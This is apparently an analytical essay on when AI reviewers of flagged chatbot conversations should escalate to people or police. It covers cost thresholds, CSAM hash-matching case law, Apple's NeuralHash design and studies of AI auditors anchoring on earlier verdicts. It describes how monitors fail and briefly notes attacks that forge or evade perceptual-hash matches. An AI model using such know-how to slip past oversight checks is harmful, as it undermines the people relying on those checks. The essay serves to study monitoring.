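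The detector's flags are far above that line, since 0.9% of them are dangerous. Even the flags that the AI reviewer dismisses are far above it, since about 0.1% of them are dangerous. Having a person read all 9,910 dismissed flags would cost about $99,000 and prevent nine or ten misses, a benefit of about $950,000. On these numbers, the AI reviewer should close cases only if it can identify those with a much lower risk than the average dismissed flag.

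A company may not have enough reviewers to follow the cost rule. Suppose it has 200 hours of reviewers' time, enough for 1,200 of the 10,095 flags. The best it can do is rank the flags by probability of harm and read from the top. If the 1,200th case has a 0.5% chance of being harmful, the threshold in practice is 0.5%, fifty times what the cost rule recommends.

That gap measures what the staff shortage costs. Reading the next case in the queue would cost $10 and prevent an average loss of $500, so an extra hour of reading would cost $60 and prevent about $3,000 in losses. If a company disclosed its working threshold, outsiders could see whether it was dismissing cases because they were harmless or because it had too few staff. The shortage may be real. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a "tiny group" that cannot keep up. If the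 harm happens while a case is waiting, the delay has the same effect as a dismissal, so the company also has to consider urgency when it orders the queue.

If reviewers miss half of the harmful cases, or fail to act effectively on half of them, the average review prevents half as much harm and the threshold doubles to 0.02%. In the Tumbler Ridge case, for example, OpenAI paid for the review but got none of the benefit, if the province is right that a call would have prevented the attack.

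Reading a conversation can also harm an innocent user if the reviewer wrongly reports them. Suppose reviewers wrongly report one in every thousand innocent users whose conversations they read, and each false report does $50,000 of damage through a police visit, a lost job or a frightened family. This adds $50 to the average cost of reading a harmless case and raises the threshold to about 0.06%.

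| Assumption | A person should read the case if p is above |
|---|---|
| Basic rule | 0.01% |
| Readers act on only half of the harmful cases | 0.02% |
| Readers wrongly report one innocent user in 1,000 | 0.06% |
| Staff can read only 1,200 flags | 0.5% |

**Poor calibration.** The rule also depends on a reliable value of p. A reviewer is well calibrated if about one in 100 of the cases it gives a 1% chance of harm turn out to be harmful. If it gives some cases a probability of 0.005% when the true figure is 0.1%, the rule would dismiss them, saving $10 per review at an average cost of $100 per case.

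Checking calibration at such low probabilities takes a very large sample. By the rule of three, staff would have to read 30,000 dismissed cases and find no harmful ones to be confident that fewer than one in 10,000 was harmful. That is about three times the number of flags in the whole example. A company could collect the sample over several months, but its reviewer and users would probably change in that time.

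### Judges that escalate when unsure

Researchers have studied a narrower version of the problem, in which a model assesses when its own verdict is reliable. In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) had language models judge which of two answers people would prefer. Those models are now old, but the method does not depend on a particular model.

The first test was whether the judges' confidence matched how often they agreed with people. GPT-4-turbo agreed with the human majority in 72% of cases on one set of chatbot answers. Its confidence, measured by the probability it assigned to its verdict, differed from its actual rate of agreement by about 22 percentage points on average and tended to be too high. Asking the model to state its confidence in words or numbers worked no better, since those statements barely distinguished its correct verdicts from its wrong ones.

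Overconfidence is a problem for Microsoft's rule, which allows human review when the automated reviewer's confidence is below a threshold, because an overconfident reviewer will seldom report confidence that low.

Jung and colleagues got better confidence estimates by simulating a panel of annotators. They showed the model a few examples of one annotator's preferences and asked for a verdict, repeated this with examples from other annotators, and averaged the results. Confidence fell when the simulated annotators disagreed. The average gap shrank from about 22 points to under 10 for GPT-4-turbo, and from 37 to under 8 for Mistral-7B, a much smaller model.

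They then set the threshold by testing it on cases that people had already labelled:

1. Choose a tolerable rate of disagreement with people, such as 10%.
2. Start with a very strict confidence threshold, such as 0.999, and count how often the judge disagrees with people on the labelled cases above it.
3. Calculate an upper bound on the true rate of disagreement, to allow for luck in a small sample. If the judge was wrong on 15 of 300 cases, the observed rate is 5% and the upper bound is about 7%.
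4. Lower the threshold step by step, and stop before the upper bound exceeds 10%.

The judge gives no verdict below the threshold and passes the case to a stronger model with its own threshold. If the strongest model's confidence is also below its threshold, the case goes unjudged. The researchers repeated the experiment 1,000 times on summaries of online posts, with a different split of the data each time and a target of 90% agreement.

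| Method | Share of cases judged | Trials that reached 90% agreement |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo judges everything | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4-turbo judges when its own confidence is at least 90% | 89.6% | 42.0% |
| Chain of three models with tested thresholds | 55.7% | 90.8% |

Relying on the model's confidence without testing it failed more often than it succeeded. The tested thresholds met their guarantee, but they left 44% of cases undecided. If an AI reviewer left the same share of the 10,095 flags to people, they would have to read about 4,500 cases, which would take roughly 750 hours.

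The guarantee does not carry over directly to flagged conversations, because it concerns overall agreement. Only 95 of the 10,095 flags are dangerous, so a reviewer that dismissed every flag would miss every dangerous case and still agree with a perfect human reader 99% of the time.

A company would do better to set the threshold using only cases known to be harmful. If it had 300 of them, from confirmed incidents and planted tests, and wanted the same 90% confidence that the reviewer missed no more than 5% of harmful cases, it could accept a threshold at which the reviewer wrongly dismissed nine or fewer of the 300. That confidence would apply only to cases similar to the 300. The company could then count how many harmless cases the threshold sent to its staff.

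### Telling someone outside the company

The threshold for reporting a user should be much higher than the threshold for reading their conversation, because a mistaken report does much more harm. Let p be the probability that a report is correct, B the harm that a correct report prevents, and F the damage from a false one. Reporting is worthwhile when p × B exceeds (1 − p) × F, or equivalently when p > F/(F + B).

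If a false report to the police costs $50,000 and a correct one prevents $100,000 of harm, the threshold for reporting is a one-in-three chance of danger. A conversation with a 5% chance of being dangerous is 500 times above the basic threshold for reading, so it should go to a human reader at once. But 5% is below one third, so the reader should not call the police without finding out more.

In June 2025, the attacker's account met OpenAI's threshold for human review but not its threshold for referral to the police. The company has since made its criteria for police referral more flexible, and O'Leary also promised periodic checks of the thresholds its automated systems use for violence. If a company lowers only the automated threshold, its staff will read more conversations but may still report none of them, while lowering only the police threshold has no effect on cases that no person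 has read.

If reporting a potential mass shooter could prevent harm valued at $100 million, the formula's threshold for reporting falls to about 0.05%, and OpenAI would report some 2,000 harmless people for each attacker. Police could hardly investigate them all carefully, and the attacker might get the same brief visit as everyone else. Users would also learn that police visit people who type dark thoughts into a chatbot. Some would stop typing them, including people the chatbot might have steered towards help, and OpenAI would lose the warning signs its system depends on.

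The formula also allows only two choices, reporting now or doing nothing. When there is a small chance of a terrible outcome, it usually makes sense to find out more first, which is the purpose of OpenAI's deeper investigation. Reading the user's other conversations or searching for a second account does far less harm than a false report. For the man who asked about the lobby, a remark last week about a thriller might lower the probability of an attack enough to close the case, though an attacker could also lie about a thriller.

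Canada has considered giving outside experts part of the decision. According to CIPPIC, Solomon and Altman reportedly discussed protocols under which Canadian experts would assess flagged conversations and decide which ones should go to the police. Experts without a commercial interest might weigh the harms more fairly. The arrangement would also expose sensitive conversations to more people, and most of those conversations would involve users who pose no danger.

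The law professor Michael Geist would rather have AI companies disclose more about how they handle such cases than report more users, as the title of his column *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (2026) indicates. Disclosure and increased reporting are compatible up to a point, since the public needs to know how often companies apply a reporting threshold, and what follows, to judge whether it is too high or too low. OpenAI could ask the police for the outcome of each of its roughly 200 referrals and publish the share in which police found a real threat. However, police may be unable to discuss some cases, and a visit that prevents an attack can later look like a false alarm.

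### Recording a decision not to escalate

A referral leaves traces with the police and perhaps a court. A decision not to refer leaves only what the company chooses to write down. In addition to the model version, the passages read and the other fields that any review needs, the record of such a decision should contain the following:

| Item | What it would settle |
|---|---|
| Which threshold the case fell below: human reading, deeper investigation or outside report | Whether anybody read the case before the company closed it |
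| The criteria in force, with a finding on each | Whether staff applied a bad rule correctly or a good rule badly |
| The estimated probability of harm and how the reviewer reached it | Whether the estimate was reasonable given what was known then |
| Each person's recommendation, and who made the final decision | Whether a manager overruled the reviewers |
| Any part played by lack of staff or time | Whether the case was low-risk or merely low in the queue |
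| Action taken instead, such as a ban | Whether the company considered that the user might return |
| Events that would reopen the case | Whether someone must look again when the facts or criteria change |

For the first item, an AI reviewer's dismissal and an investigator's decision not to call the police have to be separate entries. "No referral" would describe both, but if the AI reviewer dismissed the case, a person may never have read any of the conversation.

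The fourth item would resolve the dispute between the two accounts of Tumbler Ridge. It has to record any disagreement among the reviewers, because a single agreed conclusion would hide that several of them had wanted to call the police.

Companies have a reason to avoid recording how staff handle flagged conversations. A note showing that a manager rejected an employee's recommendation to call the police would be powerful evidence for a plaintiff. If keeping records is voluntary, a cautious lawyer may advise staff to discuss hard cases by telephone. A legal duty to record these decisions would remove that choice, and courts could count a missing record against the company.

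Somebody has to act on the last item. A new flag, a second account or a change in the referral criteria should bring the old case back to a person, who needs the conversation as well as the record. The company therefore has to keep the text of near misses for longer than ordinary chats, under tight restrictions and with a fixed deletion date. If the man from the lobby case opened a new account a month later and asked about body armour, the reviewer could compare that conversation with his first one.

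## Child abuse reports and whether a person looked first

US law requires companies to report apparent child sexual abuse material (CSAM) once they know of it, whereas OpenAI decides for itself when a user's threat of violence justifies a call to the police. Companies have used software to search private files for CSAM and report the files' owners for well over a decade. US courts disagree about whether it matters that nobody at the company looked at the files first.

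### How matching and reporting work

Companies send these reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a nonprofit that runs a reporting line called the CyberTipline and forwards the reports to the police. The law does not require companies to search for the material, and a company that never searches will have little to report, but many search anyway. Google alone sent 547,875 reports in 2020, according to *United States v. Johnson* (2026), a ruling by the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, in a case that began with 19 of those reports.

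Google's software compares uploads with material its staff have already seen:

1. A trained reviewer opens a file, decides that it shows apparent abuse, and assigns one of four categories based on the child's stage of development and the type of content.
2. Software computes the file's hash, a short fingerprint like those used in tamper-evident logs, and adds it to a list. Google keeps the hash but apparently not the image.
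3. Software hashes new uploads and compares them with the list.
4. If a hash matches, Google reports the user. Sometimes a reviewer opens the new file first, and sometimes the report goes out automatically.

Changing a single pixel defeats an ordinary hash. Companies therefore also use perceptual hashes, which give similar values for pictures that look similar. A simple version shrinks a picture to a grid of 64 grey squares and writes 1 for each square brighter than the average and 0 for each darker one. A resized copy produces nearly the same 64 digits. The software counts the digits that differ and declares a match if the count is within a set limit. A higher limit catches more altered copies, but also more unrelated pictures.

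The list can also be wrong. In a 2024 case, Facebook reported a match to an image that did not meet the legal definition of CSAM. One such mistake by a reviewer can lead to false reports about everyone who has a copy of the image.

### Why the Wilson ruling turned on who had looked

In June 2015, Google's software flagged four images attached to Luke Wilson's emails as matches for known child abuse images. Nobody at Google or the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children opened them. An officer in San Diego opened them without a warrant and used descriptions of what he saw to obtain warrants for Wilson's email account and home. A judge convicted Wilson and sentenced him to 11 years in prison. The Ninth Circuit overturned the conviction in *United States v. Wilson* (2021).

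The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution restricts searches by the government but not by private companies. If a company searches something on its own initiative, police can usually repeat that search without a warrant, as long as they go no further than the company did. The Supreme Court set this limit in two older cases. In one, FedEx staff opened a damaged package and found white powder, and federal agents could look inside without a warrant because they would learn nothing new. In the other, films reached the wrong recipient, who read the explicit labels on the boxes but couldn't view the films, so the FBI needed a warrant to project them.

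The Ninth Circuit compared Google's match to the labels on the film boxes. Google had told the officer only the category of the images. He learned who and what they showed, and whether they were illegal, by opening them. Google had no copy of the earlier images to show him, and the court record did not identify the employee who had seen them.

The government replied that an employee had already seen identical images in other people's files. The judges answered that Fourth Amendment rights are personal, so looking at a stranger's copy does not reduce Wilson's privacy in his own. If police find papers in one house that mention identical papers in another, they still need a warrant to enter the second house.

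Under the ruling, police can still act on an automated report by asking a judge for a warrant to open the files. The court thought they might have obtained one in this case if they had explained how Google's screening worked. Evidence of a detector's accuracy can therefore help police get a warrant, but the ruling still requires one. By the time of the appeal, the San Diego task force had begun seeking warrants for files that nobody at the company had viewed.

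Police can follow this rule only if the report shows which files a person has opened. In the Fourth Circuit's *United States v. Lowers* (2026), Google had matched 156 files in one account. A reviewer had opened 31 of them, and the report identified which. A detective then opened at least three of the other 125 without a warrant, which the court held was unlawful. The rule would have let her open any of the 31 without one.

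### The courts that disagree

A California appeals court upheld the same officer's search of Wilson's images in a separate state prosecution. Two federal appeals courts, the Fifth and Sixth Circuits, had also allowed police to open matched files that no employee had viewed. The Second Circuit agreed with the federal ruling in Wilson's case in *United States v. Maher* in 2024, as did the Fourth Circuit in March 2026.

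The most detailed reply to them is the Eleventh Circuit's *United States v. Brillhart* (July 2026). The court rejected the comparison with a film box because a label is somebody's description of a film, whereas software computes a hash from the file's contents. If the match is practically certain, an officer who opens the file learns nothing important that the first reviewer had not already established. The court added that a computer comparing hashes is probably less likely to confuse two images than a person looking at them.

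This argument is strong for exact hashes. An investigator testified in that case that two files with the same hash are the same file, and nobody offered contrary evidence. The argument is weaker for perceptual hashes. In the Fourth Circuit case, Google stated that its system found "exact or very similar" images. The prosecutor put the odds of a false match at one in 9.2 quintillion, but the government had submitted no evidence of the system's accuracy. Such odds describe the chance that two different files share an exact hash, not how often a system that accepts similar images picks the wrong one.

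Google's video tool can flag a video if any part of it resembles known material. The D.C. Circuit knew of no court that had allowed police to rely on such an inexact match, and it left the question open. The detective in that case had already opened a few of the files when a prosecutor told him to request a warrant for them. A magistrate judge then refused to sign one because he thought it was unnecessary.

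| Court and case | Can police open a matched file that nobody at the company viewed, without a warrant? | Conviction |
|---|---|---|
| Fifth Circuit, *Reddick* (2018) | Yes | Stood |
| Sixth Circuit, *Miller* (2020) | Yes | Stood |
| Ninth Circuit, *Wilson* (2021) | No | Overturned |
| Second Circuit, *Maher* (2024) | No | Stood: police had acted in good faith |
| Fourth Circuit, *Lowers* (March 2026) | No | Stood: the later evidence was too loosely connected to the search |
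| Eleventh Circuit, *Brillhart* (July 2026) | Yes | Stood |
| D.C. Circuit, *Johnson* (July 2026) | Undecided | Stood: police had relied on the magistrate |

The warrant rule did not help most of these defendants, even where the court accepted it, but police cannot count on that outcome. The Wisconsin State Public Defender's *Eastern District holds that investigators violated 4th Amendment* (2025) describes a federal trial court that found a violation and refused to excuse it as a good-faith mistake.

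Wisconsin's Supreme Court reached a different result in January 2026. Snapchat's software had flagged a file that Michael Gasper uploaded, and the court held that police had not gone beyond the company's search. According to FindLaw's *State v. Gasper*, the only witness on the software's reliability was a detective speaking from experience. Gasper has asked the US Supreme Court to hear the case. The docket for *Gasper v. Wisconsin* (2026) shows that Wisconsin declined to respond, and that the Court then requested a response and listed the petition for discussion on September 28. Wallentine, a former Utah police chief, advises officers to find out which rule applies where they work.

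Human review can therefore stop a false report about a user, but it can also remove the need for a warrant. Where courts follow Wilson, police need a warrant to open a file that the company reported without opening. If an employee opened it first, police can look at it without a warrant, even if the employee misunderstood what it shows.

### Photographs for a doctor

In February 2021, a San Francisco father named Mark photographed his toddler's genitals for a medical consultation. His phone automatically copied the pictures to Google's cloud. Two days later, Google notified him that it had disabled his account over "harmful content". The New York Times' *A dad took photos of his naked toddler for the doctor* (2022) reported his case and a similar one in Houston.

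The pictures were new, so their hashes could not have been on any list. A classifier trained to recognise previously unseen abuse images flagged them, and a human reviewer confirmed the flag. Google told the newspaper that its reviewers had not noticed any rash or redness. They missed the medical reason for the pictures, which may not have been visible in them. A message from the doctor's office would have explained that reason better than a second look at the same image.

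According to the digital rights group EFF, Google's staff also looked through Mark's entire collection of family and friend photos. Human review did not correct the classifier's mistake, and it exposed far more of his private life than the flagged pictures had.

Police in both cities cleared the fathers. The Independent's *Google accused of sparking 10-month probe into innocent father* reports that the San Francisco investigation lasted nearly ten months. Mark sent Google the police department's finding that he had committed no crime, but the company rejected his appeal. He lost his phone plan and more than a decade of emails, contacts and photographs. After the newspaper contacted Google, the company still refused to restore his account.

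A company can prohibit images that the law allows, so Google did not have to take Mark back after the police finding. But Google had told him the material "might be illegal", and police had since examined that possibility with more evidence than Google's reviewers had. If the people deciding an appeal ignore such evidence, they mostly repeat the original decision. These two cases can't show how often Google makes this mistake, and many parents in the same position would not want to tell a reporter about it.

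### Apple's 30 matches

In August 2021, Apple announced a design meant to keep anyone from looking at a user's pictures because of one or two false matches. The phone would compute a perceptual hash, called NeuralHash, of each photo on its way to iCloud, Apple's online storage. It would attach an encrypted voucher containing the result and a small copy of the photo. Apple could not read any voucher until about 30 photos in the account matched known CSAM.

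The lock used a technique called secret sharing. Two points determine a straight line, but infinitely many lines pass through a single point. A more complicated curve can require 30 points. The phone would hide the account's key in such a curve and put one point in each voucher, and Apple's servers could extract a point only from a voucher that matched. Apple would learn nothing about the key until it had 30 points, when it could calculate the key, open the matching vouchers and have an employee look at the pictures.

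ITPro's *Apple shifts stance on CSAM scanning following widespread criticism* quotes Apple's promise that it would never set the threshold too low to keep false alarms to one in a trillion accounts. A simple calculation shows how a threshold can achieve this. Suppose an innocent user has 100,000 photos and each has a one in 100,000 chance of a false match. This error rate is invented. The user would have one false match on average, and if the errors are independent, the chance of reaching each threshold is as follows:

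| Matches needed before Apple can look | Chance that this innocent account reaches the threshold |
|---|---|
| 1 | 63% |
| 2 | 26% |
| 5 | 0.4% |
| 10 | About 1 in 9 million |
| 30 | Less than 1 in a trillion trillion |

Even if the user averaged five false matches, the chance of reaching 30 would still be below one in a trillion. However, the errors may not be independent. Someone who takes 30 nearly identical pictures of the same scene could get 30 false matches from a single error.

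People could also cause errors deliberately. The blog Educated Guesswork discusses two attacks on NeuralHash, altering an image so that it no longer matches and creating a harmless image that matches. An attacker could send somebody 30 of these forged images. Apple's employee would probably recognise them as harmless, but only after looking at them.

The threshold also meant that the system would miss a person with 29 known abuse images. It would also miss someone with any number of new images, since no list contained them.

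Critics also worried about who would control the list. The threshold limited how much Apple could see, but the same software could search for any picture, and users could not tell from a list of hashes whether a government had added a political cartoon. Bloomberg Law's *Google-Flagged Child Porn Case Shows Court Split on Privacy* reported in September 2021 that Apple had delayed the plan after privacy advocates warned that it could lead to scanning for other content. Apple abandoned the plan in December 2022.

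### Reports with nothing to investigate

The CyberTipline received 21.3 million reports in 2025, containing 61.8 million files, according to NCMEC's *The work never stops* (2026). Reports linked to generative AI rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. Amazon's AI services sent 1.1 million of those 1.5 million, and NCMEC says those reports from Amazon contained "no actionable information".

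Bloomberg reported that Amazon had found the material in data it collected to train AI models. Such a report may help keep an illegal image out of a model, but it doesn't give police a suspect if it omits where the image came from. Another version of the centre's statistics, NCMEC's *Generative AI*, gives the 2025 total as "more than 400,000", which is about the total without Amazon's reports.

The reporting form made the figures harder to interpret. It has a checkbox labelled "Generative AI", which companies use to mean different things, as Stanford researcher Pfefferkorn and colleagues found. A tick could mean that AI made the image, that a user asked a chatbot for one, or that the company found an old photograph in its training data. Someone who counts the ticks may conclude that AI generated over a million abuse images, even though most of the reports concern something else.

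OpenAI's reports also rose, from 947 in the first half of 2024 to 75,027 in the first half of 2025, according to the news site TechStory. A company files more reports when it gains users, lets them upload more images or improves its detectors, so the increase does not show that abuse itself grew 79-fold.

Complaints about weak reports extend beyond AI companies. According to ThreatCluster's *NCMEC reports surge in child exploitation linked to AI*, the US Senate Judiciary Committee is investigating eight companies, including Meta and Roblox, which together submitted about 17 million reports. Many lacked details that investigators needed.

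The *Lowers* case shows how slowly police may act even on a fairly complete report. Google reported the files within three days of the upload in September 2019. NCMEC estimated the user's location from the IP address and sent the report to the wrong county in Virginia, where it sat for about six months. The county's investigator then traced the address to a different city. Police there searched a family's home in October 2020, more than a year after the upload, and learned that the son they were looking for had moved to North Carolina. If companies send a million more reports without useful details, police have to sort through those before they reach one like this.

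### What carries over to conversations

A company could keep hashes of known attack prompts, but a user can word the same plan in many ways, and most dangerous conversations have no earlier copy that a person has judged. An AI reviewer's verdict is therefore more like the classifier's flag on Mark's photographs than like a hash match.

That difference could affect the law, because the courts that let police open unviewed files relied on an earlier human judgement and an almost perfect match. The Eleventh Circuit expressly left open whether a private search needs a person. In the worked example with 10 million conversations, only 46% of the cases that the AI reviewer forwarded were dangerous. If the company sent those to the police before any person had read them, an officer would have a weak argument for opening them without a warrant.

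The log of a referral should therefore record which messages a person read and which only software scanned. In the Florida case, the sheriff received two months of a man's chats. If staff in a similar case had read only one evening of them, a single "human reviewed" entry would suggest that they had read everything. The *Lowers* report avoided this by marking each of the 156 files separately.

Apple's threshold is less useful for conversations because flags on the same user are rarely independent. Suppose a reviewer has a 1% chance of mistaking a harmless message for a threat. If its mistakes were independent, the chance of three in a row would be one in a million. But if the man who asked about the lobby is writing a thriller and the reviewer misses this, it may misread every scene for the same reason. Thirty flags could then be hardly more informative than one. A company would learn more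 from a different kind of evidence, such as an attempt to buy a weapon.

A referral should give the police both sides of the conversation, the reason for the flag, and the human reader's conclusion. If the report form has a box for "threat of violence", it has to specify whether that includes fiction, or the totals will be as hard to interpret as those for generative AI.

Mark's case shows that companies also need to hear back from police. Google learned of the police finding only because Mark sent it, and it changed nothing. A referral could include a case number that police use to report what they found. If they found no crime, a reviewer who had not taken part in the first decision could reopen the account's case with the new evidence.

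## An experiment on AI auditors that read other AIs' reports

A reviewer who took no part in the first decision may still repeat it if the case file states it. *Audit Without Verification* (Arslan, 2026) measured how often this happens when the first readers and the auditor are all AI models. The experiment concerns faulty goods in a simulated supply chain, and it is useful here because it separates what the first readers observed from what they concluded.

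### Six agents and one planted defect

The supply chain had six steps: certifying the raw material, manufacture, quality inspection, freight, and intake at a distributor and then at a shop. An AI agent handled each step and filed a report on it. In half the runs, Arslan planted a single defect at one of the first five steps, either a quantity that contradicted earlier figures or a missing record. Each of these runs had a matching run without the defect, which made it possible to count false alarms.

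Arslan wrote 480 cases and ran each one five times under each of 12 versions of the set-up, with and without the defect. That makes 57,600 runs, or 345,600 requests to the six agents. Arslan ran the whole experiment twice, once with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Mini as all six agents (the "GPT chains") and once with Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 (the "Claude chains").

The agents could not read each other's reports. An agent that noticed a problem could escalate it, giving the type of problem, the step where it suspected the defect began, and an explanation in free text. A different model, Qwen3-30B, acted as the auditor, reading the six reports and naming the step where the defect began. A random guess among the five possible steps would be right 20% of the time.

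Some agents had instructions that made each of them individually responsible for flagging problems, while others shared the responsibility. Before collecting any data, Arslan publicly registered the hypothesis that sharing responsibility would suppress escalation more when the six steps belonged to several companies than when they belonged to one. The results did not support this. The estimated effect was +1.1 percentage points for the GPT chains (95% confidence interval −3.1 to +5.2) and −1.3 points for the Claude chains (−4.1 to +1.5).

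The findings about the auditor come from other analyses. Arslan planned some of these in advance as descriptive analyses but devised the most important one later, so its replications matter more than they would for a registered test.

### What the auditor took from the reports

In 95% of runs with a defect, the auditor named a step that at least one agent had already suggested. When the suggestions included the correct step, the auditor named it 70.5% of the time for the GPT chains and 80.6% for the Claude chains.

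In 59.5% of the GPT-chain runs, however, no agent had suggested the true step. The auditor found it in only 4.1% of those runs, far less often than a random guess would. When Arslan gave the same auditor the raw documents from the same runs instead of the reports, it found the true step 60.3% of the time, so the reports had misled it. GPT-4.1 Mini's suggestions were especially poor when a record was missing, because it suggested the first step in 95% of those cases.

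For the clean runs, Arslan told the auditor that a defect might or might not exist.

| What the agents did in the clean run | Runs | Auditor blamed an innocent party |
|---|---|---|
| All stayed silent (both chains) | 7,996 | 0% |
| At least one raised a false alarm (GPT chains) | 2,868 | 34.4% |
| At least one raised a false alarm (Claude chains) | 281 | 62.6% |

The zero is correct, because those runs had no defect, but it is less reassuring given that the auditor reported a defect in only about 40% of the runs that had one. In the Claude chains, the auditor blamed somebody more often after a false alarm than when a real defect existed. Arslan concludes that the auditor mostly relayed the agents' alarms and did little to check them.

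The auditor was also sensitive to its instructions. When an earlier prompt stated that somebody had introduced a defect, the auditor reported one in 62.3% and 83.3% of the clean runs in which every agent had stayed silent. Arslan discarded those results because they measured obedience to a false premise. They are still relevant to how a company words its instructions, since telling an AI reviewer that a conversation "was flagged for violence" is a weaker hint of the same kind.

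### Deleting one field

Reports differ from raw documents in many ways, so comparing the two cannot show which difference misled the auditor. Arslan therefore changed each report only by deleting the clause that gave the suspected origin. In the table, "right" means at least one agent had suggested the true step, and "wrong" means none had.

| Chain | Agents' suggestions | Accuracy with the field | Accuracy without it | Change in points |
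|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | Wrong | 4.1% | 45.2% | +41.2 |
| GPT | Right | 70.5% | 55.7% | −14.7 |
| Claude | Wrong | 8.7% | 35.4% | +26.7 |
| Claude | Right | 80.6% | 71.6% | −9.0 |

When the GPT chains' suggestions were wrong, the share of the auditor's answers that matched one of them fell from 94.4% to 3.4%. Accuracy recovered only part of the way to the 60.3% that the auditor reached from the raw documents, so the reports must lose or obscure something else.

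Arslan checked several other explanations. The auditor declined to answer fewer hard cases without the field, so declining them does not explain its improvement. The agents' free text sometimes revealed the true step, but leaving out those runs did not change the gain for the GPT chains and reduced it to 20.1 points for the Claude chains. Arslan had originally tested the two versions of the reports two days apart, but repeating both in a single shuffled batch gave nearly the same results.

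### When hiding the conclusion pays

Deleting the field helps in some runs and hurts in others, so its overall effect depends on how often the agents are wrong. Let w be the share of runs in which their suggestions are wrong. For the GPT chains:

1. Deletion gains 41.2 points in a share w of the runs and loses 14.7 points in the rest.
2. The average change is 41.2 × w − 14.7 × (1 − w).
3. This is positive when w is greater than 14.7/(41.2 + 14.7), or about **26%**.

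The same calculation for the Claude chains gives a break-even point of 9.0/(26.7 + 9.0), or about 25%. Their suggestions were wrong in 27% of runs, close to that point, and deletion barely changed the auditor's overall accuracy. The GPT chains' suggestions were wrong in 59.5% of runs, so deletion clearly improved accuracy.

The 26% figure could be as low as 9% or as high as 42% if the gain and the loss are at the ends of Arslan's confidence intervals. It also changes with the auditor and the task, as the replications show.

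| Auditor or setting | Gain where GPT chains were wrong | Gain where Claude chains were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as auditor | +38.3 | +25.9 |
| GPT-5 as auditor | +23.1 | +8.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 as auditor | +39.0 | +30.5 |
| Simulated software production | +47.7 | +61.1 |

The gain appeared every time, but the loss was less consistent. In the software setting, where six vendors' agents built, tested and released a program, Arslan found no clear loss, apparently because the rest of the record was enough to locate the fault. But one of the two stronger auditors (GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 5) lost 30 points on the GPT chains when the suggestions were right, which would raise the break-even point above 40%. Stronger models were also not always more independent. Without the field, GPT-5 found the true step in 28.1% of the GPT-chain runs with wrong suggestions, compared with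 45.2% for the much smaller Qwen model.

Both settings are simulations, and only two models, neither among the strongest, played the agents. The runs were split by whether the agents' suggestions were right or wrong, not at random, so the two groups may differ in other ways. Only one person checked the planted defects. Arslan suggests storing conclusions separately from observations rather than deleting them everywhere, so that an organisation can withhold the conclusions from the auditor and still show them to others.

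### Applying the result to flagged conversations

The file on a flagged conversation also mixes evidence, such as the messages from the man who asked about the lobby, with conclusions, such as "dismiss as fiction." *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) puts an agent's own account in the lowest grade of audit evidence, because nothing stops the agent from getting it wrong or making it up.

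The 26% break-even figure does not apply here because it treats every mistake as equally bad. In the worked example, only about 0.1% of the flags the AI reviewer dismisses are dangerous. That is far below 26%, so under the formula it would be better to show the second reader the dismissal, even if that reader agreed with every dismissal and missed every dangerous case.

Suppose, for illustration, that hiding the verdict changed a second reader's accuracy by the same amounts as in the GPT chains. Among 10,000 dismissed conversations, ten of them dangerous, the second reader would catch about four more dangerous conversations and wrongly escalate about 1,470 more harmless ones. With the invented costs used earlier, $10 for a further review and $100,000 for a miss, the company would spend about $14,700 to avoid about $400,000 of harm, so hiding the verdict would be worthwhile even though the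 second reader made many more mistakes.

A test by Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, is closer to content moderation. They used 441 human-labelled messages from a system that checks messaging campaigns for prohibited content. An older classifier had mislabelled about half. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of those mistakes when it was told nothing about the earlier label, but only 11.3% when the prompt included the wrong label and presented the task as a revision. When the researchers supplied a false earlier label for messages the classifier had labelled correctly, 10.2% of GPT-4.1's correct verdicts changed to match it.

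Kapetanovic and colleagues also tried telling the model to disregard earlier verdicts. On average, this prevented the loss of accuracy on the messages the classifier had got right, but it did not help in a separate test with numerical scores. They regard omitting the earlier verdict as the direct safeguard.

Giving the second reader access to the evidence is not enough if the first reader's verdict stays in the file. In *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026), AI judges assessed other agents' work and had tools to check the results themselves, for example by querying a database that an agent had filled. A false note that an expert had already reviewed the work overturned up to 40% of the judges' correct verdicts. In most such reversals by the two Claude judges, the model checked the evidence, reached the right conclusion and then overrode it to agree with the note. For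 Claude Sonnet 4.6, a one-line instruction not to defer cut these reversals from 18% to 5%, but it also reduced how often a correct note led the model to fix its own mistakes, from 30% to 12%.

A record that nothing was found can mislead in the same way. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, asked AI judges to spot answers that cited outdated internet standards. Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 23 of 24 such citations when given only the texts of the old and new standards. It caught one when the prompt also contained a line from an incomplete record that listed the old standard as still in force. Changing the line to "no replacement recorded", which was true, did not solve the problem. An entry such as "earlier chats searched, no threat found" could similarly mislead a second reader of the lobby case if the search had missed last week's messages.

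### People who see the machine's verdict first

Replacing the second AI reader with a person does not remove the problem. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) summarises evidence of automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. It also reports that the strength of this bias depends on the task and the interface.

Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, asked 150 people to judge defendants from witness statements, with advice from a supposed AI system. When the advice was wrong, 66.2% of those who judged before seeing it were correct, compared with 36.8% of those who saw it first. When the advice was right, 63.2% of those who saw it first judged both cases correctly, compared with 35.1% of those who judged before seeing it.

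The people who judged first then saw the wrong advice and gave a final verdict. Only 43.2% of these verdicts were correct, not significantly better than the other group's 34.2% at the same step. Forming an independent opinion first helped little when people could revise it after seeing the machine's, so a company that wants the benefit has to keep the original opinion.

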